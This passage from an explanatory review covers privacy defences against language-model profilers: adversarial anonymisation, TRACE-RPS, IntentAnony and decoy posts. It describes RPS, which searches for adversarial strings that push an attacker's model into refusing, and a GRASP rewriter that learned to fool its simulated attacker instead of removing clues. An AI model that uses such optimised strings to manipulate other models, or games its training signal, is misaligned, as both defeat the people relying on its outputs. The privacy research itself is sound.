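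No published study appears to have tested Aegis-style decoys on a language-model profiler. A useful test would make three copies of real timelines from people whose home state is known, adding topical decoys to the first, invented personal details to the second and neutral posts to the third. Several profilers would then predict the state from each copy, with and without a warning about decoys. The neutral posts would show how much of any protection came from diluting the timeline alone.

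## Rewriting posts with language models

A language model that can detect a revealing remark can also help the user remove it. Rewriting posts this way is the main alternative to decoys, and it changes the user's own posts instead of adding to them.

Earlier programs rewrote posts by swapping words. *Adversary for Social Good* (Li, Chen and Wu, 2022) describes a program that replaces words in a tweet or blog post until a stand-in classifier gets the author's attribute wrong, in the hope that the attacker's classifier will make the same mistake. Tagvisor also looked for changes that would fool a classifier. Most newer methods instead try to remove evidence of the attribute from the post.

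### Infer, rewrite, repeat

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*, introduced adversarial anonymisation, which has two language models take turns:

1. The first model plays the attacker. It reads the text, guesses the attributes the user wants to hide, and explains which clues it used.
2. The second model gets the text and the explanation, and removes those clues or makes them vaguer.
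3. The first model reads the new version, without seeing the old one, and guesses again.
4. The loop stops when the first model can no longer infer anything, or after a set number of rounds.

A version of the rewriting prompt in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* lets the model generalise details but not invent any. For example, the model can change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I", but not to "my wife and I".

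Rewriting could remove useful information from Joan's post about the bus strike. She wrote, "Day three of the #busstrike. Walked to work in the snow again." After one round, this might become "Still no buses, so I walked to work in bad weather again." If the first model still guessed New York, another round might leave only "Getting to work is a slog this week." That hides her state, but her followers no longer learn that there is a strike.

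Staab and colleagues tested the method on comments by 426 Reddit users, with at most about 700 words per person. GPT-4 rewrote the comments and was also the final attacker.

| Version of the comments | Attributes inferred correctly |
|---|---|
| Original | 86.7% |
| Identifying details masked by a Microsoft tool | 66.3% |
| Three rounds of adversarial anonymisation | 45.3% |
| Five rounds | 41.6% |

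The attacker's explanations made a large difference. Without them, five rounds of rewriting protected people less than two rounds with them.

Fifty people rated how well the method preserved the meaning of invented texts, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (fully preserved). Converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average scores were 0.79 after one round, 0.73 after two and 0.67 after three. The Microsoft tool scored 0.47, because it covers words with symbols and leaves the text hard to read.

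The results for location depended on how precise the attacker had to be. After three rounds, GPT-4 still got 46.1% of countries right, but only 1.3% of cities and no states. Specific references are easier to remove than the many small signs of a country. The low accuracy on cities and states is encouraging for Joan, although the percentages for states could come from as few as 21 people.

Using GPT-4 as both rewriter and attacker could make the method look more effective than it is, much as Aegis's tests did for Aegis, but Staab and colleagues also checked the results with other attackers. A bigger gap is that the attacker had no web access, which *AgentDoxx* (2026) notes about the evaluations of this method and two later ones. An attacker who can look up bus strikes might need only the few details that a rewriter leaves in. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) describes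 a rewriter for transcripts and tests it against agents with web search.

### Who sees the draft

To have a commercial model rewrite her posts, Joan would have to send it the unedited versions. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Look Twice before You Leap*, call this a privacy paradox, because the company receives everything she wants to hide. She could instead run a smaller model on her own computer, but when Duan and colleagues put an 8-billion-parameter model into the same loop, it removed harmless details and turned lively posts into empty summaries. This happened partly because the model flagged leaks that didn't exist and rewrote the text to remove them. Duan and colleagues therefore added a step in which the model checks each suspected leak before rewriting anything.

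In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a model of the same size specifically for rewriting. It runs on the user's device and costs about 1% as much as the GPT-4o system that produced its training examples. At first, they penalised the model only when a simulated attacker guessed the personal attribute correctly. The model learned to keep the revealing clue and reword it just enough to mislead that attacker, but a stronger attacker could still infer the attribute. When they instead penalised every confident guess, right or wrong, the model began deleting the clues.

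### TRACE-RPS: making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me!*, published in February 2026, combines rewriting with an attempt to stop the attacker's model from answering at all.

TRACE, the rewriting part, gives the rewriter a list of the words that received the most attention from a language model just before it guessed the attribute. It also provides a step-by-step account of how an attacker could reach the guess, with quotations from the post. With GPT-3.5 as the attacker, the attacker's accuracy was 37.1% when the rewriter had neither the list nor the account, about 31.5% when it had either one, and 26.9% when it had both.

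RPS keeps the user's words and adds a string of text to the post. The program starts with a handwritten fragment and replaces parts of it at random, keeping a change if the attacker's model becomes more likely to begin its reply with "I". It then searches for changes that make the next word "cannot" or "apologize", since a reply that starts this way usually continues as a refusal. Each stage can take up to 10,000 attempts.

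The table gives the percentage of attributes that each attacker inferred correctly from invented comments, with GPT-4o doing the rewriting for TRACE.

| Attacker's model | No defence | TRACE | RPS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 53.7% | 20.2% | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 56.2% | 21.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 57.1% | 18.5% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 49.7% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 2.9% |
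| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 26.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 23.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

The combination cut accuracy from around 50% to below 5% on the open models, and RPS alone accounted for most of the drop. An attacker whose model refuses can still guess at random, and would be right about 13% or 14% of the time in these tests. That is a very good result for the user, as long as the model keeps refusing.

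RPS requires a model's next-word probabilities, so the researchers could not optimise it for closed models such as GPT-4o. Users would have only TRACE to protect them from those models. On these comments, TRACE did about as well as ordinary adversarial anonymisation, which left GPT-4o's accuracy at 25.7% and Gemini's at 26.3%. TRACE had a clearer advantage on the SynthPAI comments, where it reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 33.9%, compared with 41.9% for the older method.

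### Why refusal depends on the model

Joan has to choose the added text before she posts, but the attacker can choose a model afterwards and switch to another if it refuses. Qwen 2.5, an open model that follows instructions closely, sometimes began with a refusal and then guessed anyway.

The researchers tried to address this by optimising one string for three Llama models together. The string also worked on two Llama models left out of the search, reducing accuracy to 6.9% on one and 0% on the other, but those two models are closely related to the first three. The open models in the main tests also had at most 13 billion parameters, and an attacker can now download far more capable ones.

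An attacker can also remove the string. In tests of RPS without TRACE, having GPT-4o first remove suspicious text from the posts raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 0% to 33.9% and the smaller Llama 2 model's from 1.7% to 23.6%. Rewriting would still offer some protection once the string was gone, which is a good reason to combine rewriting with the string.

For models like Qwen, the researchers used a variant called MPS, which searches for added text that makes the model give a particular wrong answer. It cut Qwen's accuracy from 57.5% to 10.3%, or to 4.4% with TRACE. But an attacker can still learn from a wrong answer. Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* with a deliberately crude program that replaced words revealing a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" with "she". An attacker who didn't know about the swap gave the true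 sex an average probability of 25%. When they told the attacker the rule, this rose to 77%.

An attacker who suspects someone of using MPS to hide their gender could likewise reverse the model's answer. A home state is much harder to recover this way, because ruling out one state leaves 49. Decoys that push an estimate too far the other way have the same weakness, as in the Facebook film tests.

### Removing only what the message does not need

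*Stop Tracking Me!* includes an example of a post by a man in Montreal about his teenage love of James Bond films. TRACE changed "Bond and those Connery movies" to "those famous movies" and "a bloke in Montreal" to "a person in a city". The attacker then guessed that the author was a woman. The rewrite hid his gender, but without the reference to Bond, a fan of the films would have little reason to publish it.

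*You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) describes a method meant to preserve the point of a post. The program, IntentAnony, first identifies what the post's author is trying to do, such as share information or express an opinion. It then lists the clues to each private attribute and decides how much detail about that attribute the message needs. Finally, it removes or blurs the clues the message doesn't need.

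In one example, a man in Oslo recommends that couples try something new together. He mentions picnics in Frogner Park with brown cheese, and a trip to the Viking Ship Museum. IntentAnony changes these details to "a local park", "our favorite cheese" and "a nearby museum", but keeps his advice and his joke about an unreliable laptop.

Shen and colleagues compared the program with adversarial anonymisation on two collections of Reddit-style comments, using the same language model for both.

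| | Adversarial anonymisation | IntentAnony |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's accuracy, PersonalReddit (65.0% on the originals) | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Attacker's accuracy, SynthPAI (60.7% on the originals) | 33.4% | 41.0% |
| Meaning preserved, PersonalReddit (out of 1) | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Meaning preserved, SynthPAI (out of 1) | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Relative cost | 2.8 | 1 |

IntentAnony preserved more of the posts' meaning in both collections, but on SynthPAI its privacy protection was nearly eight percentage points lower, with much of the gap in protecting occupation. Ten human raters found its posts more natural and scored them 7.96 out of 10 for social acceptability and expressiveness, compared with 6.82.

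The test somewhat favoured the program because the researchers had removed comments whose purpose was unclear. Purpose can be hard to judge from the text. If Joan complains about her train just to vent, the program can leave out the line and the city, but it needs to keep them if she wants the transit authority to fix the signals. She would have to tell the program which she meant.

### How well people do this themselves

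Joan could try to find and remove the clues without any software. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can do this in *Beyond PII*, a study of 240 participants in the United States. Each person read four short texts from SynthPAI and rated how likely a language model was to infer each of eight attributes. Only one attribute could be inferred from each text, but the participants didn't know that.

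On average, people recognised the attribute at risk 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none.

The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked each participant to rewrite the text to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT, with a simple prompt, succeeded for 50% of the texts.

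Many people changed the wording but left the clue. One text read "MBA felt right; doors opened career-wise & personally!" A participant who changed "MBA" to "my degree" hid the author's education, while another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA", which still revealed it. But people sometimes did better than ChatGPT. For a text about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, ChatGPT wrote "a famous palace" but left in the executed monarch and the ornate halls, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant who also removed those details hid the location.

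Wang and colleagues examined 124 of the rewrites more closely. Paraphrasing was the most common strategy but worked least often, in 37% of cases. Deleting details worked in 63% of cases and generalising them in 67%. Adding false or irrelevant information, the strategy closest to posting decoys, worked in seven of twelve cases. These rates are useful only for comparing the strategies, because the researchers picked similar numbers of successes and failures to examine.

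The texts were invented, and the participants might have tried harder if the texts had been about them. But the researchers also told them which attribute to hide, and Joan would not have that help. Someone who can't tell which of her posts are revealing will also struggle to decide which ones need decoys, so both defences need software.

### Rewriting compared with decoys

Rewriting changes the user's original posts, while decoys leave them as written. IntentAnony changes less than the earlier methods. RPS keeps the user's words but adds text that no reader would want to see, such as "simulateondo quindi phrase double NAMES" in an example from *Stop Tracking Me!*. Software that compares the meaning of two texts gave RPS a score of 98% for preserving meaning, but this score does not measure what followers would think of a post that ends in gibberish.

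Rewriting makes some posts vaguer but adds none, whereas with Aegis, followers may have to scroll past four decoys for every strongly revealing post.

Rewriting is also much less work. Joan would only have to read a suggestion and accept it, and Staab and colleagues put the cost of their most expensive version at under 3.5 cents per comment per round. Some people still won't bother. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (2026), participants described how a fictional user would react to an AI estimate of a post's privacy risk. Nine had the user publish the post unchanged, in one case because editing it would take too long.

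On platforms that allow users to edit old posts, rewriting can remove a clue from the public timeline, whereas decoys can only outweigh it. *GraphProfiler* suggests using a profiler to find the few posts behind each inference, so that a user could rewrite only those. TRACE-RPS does not identify these posts. But most of the inferences in the *GraphProfiler* test survived the deletion of the posts the profiler cited, so a user would have to repeat the search several times. As with deletion, anyone with a saved copy of the original could compare the two versions and see what the user had hidden.

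A program that checks only the latest draft can also miss clues that are harmless by themselves but revealing together. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, most leaks required a reader to connect several posts. Staab and colleagues rewrote each person's comments together, but the comment histories were short. Joan's rewriter would need to read her whole timeline before judging a new post.

The two defences also differ in how much they depend on the type of attacker. Aegis balances topics for an attacker who averages them, and RPS depends on how a particular model responds to a particular string. Deleting a clue works against more attackers, because neither a hashtag counter nor a language model can use a deleted detail. A stronger model may still notice clues that the rewriter missed.

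### When the topic is the clue

Rewriting works badly when the topic the user wants to discuss is itself revealing. Staab and colleagues give the example of a woman writing about which shade of lipstick she likes to wear. The rewriter removed every reference to her sex, but the attacker still guessed it correctly from the subject. To hide more, the rewriter would have to remove the mention of lipstick. The Californian basketball fan has the same problem, because a post about the Warriors is still about basketball however it is reworded.

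Decoys are better suited to cases where the attacker has no personal remark to rely on, only the knowledge that more women than men write about lipstick. Posts on topics that more men write about are then evidence against the guess that the user is a woman, even for a language model. By contrast, posts about Chicago do little to hide where a user lives if the user has also mentioned walking to work during a bus strike in Buffalo.

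Joan could use both rewriting and decoys. She might let software turn her complaint about the train into a general grumble without #signalfailure, but keep #rentstrike because she wants other tenants to find her post. Her two remaining topics, #NoBanNoWall and #rentstrike, average 35% for New York, 25% for California and 10% for Illinois. Adding the Chicago march as a decoy changes these to 27%, 20% and 27%. With k = 3, the gap is 7 points, so she needs one decoy instead of two.

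Nobody appears to have tested this combination on a language-model profiler. The combination would fail if her post about the rent strike mentioned her own landlord or street, so she would need to rewrite that post too but keep its hashtag.
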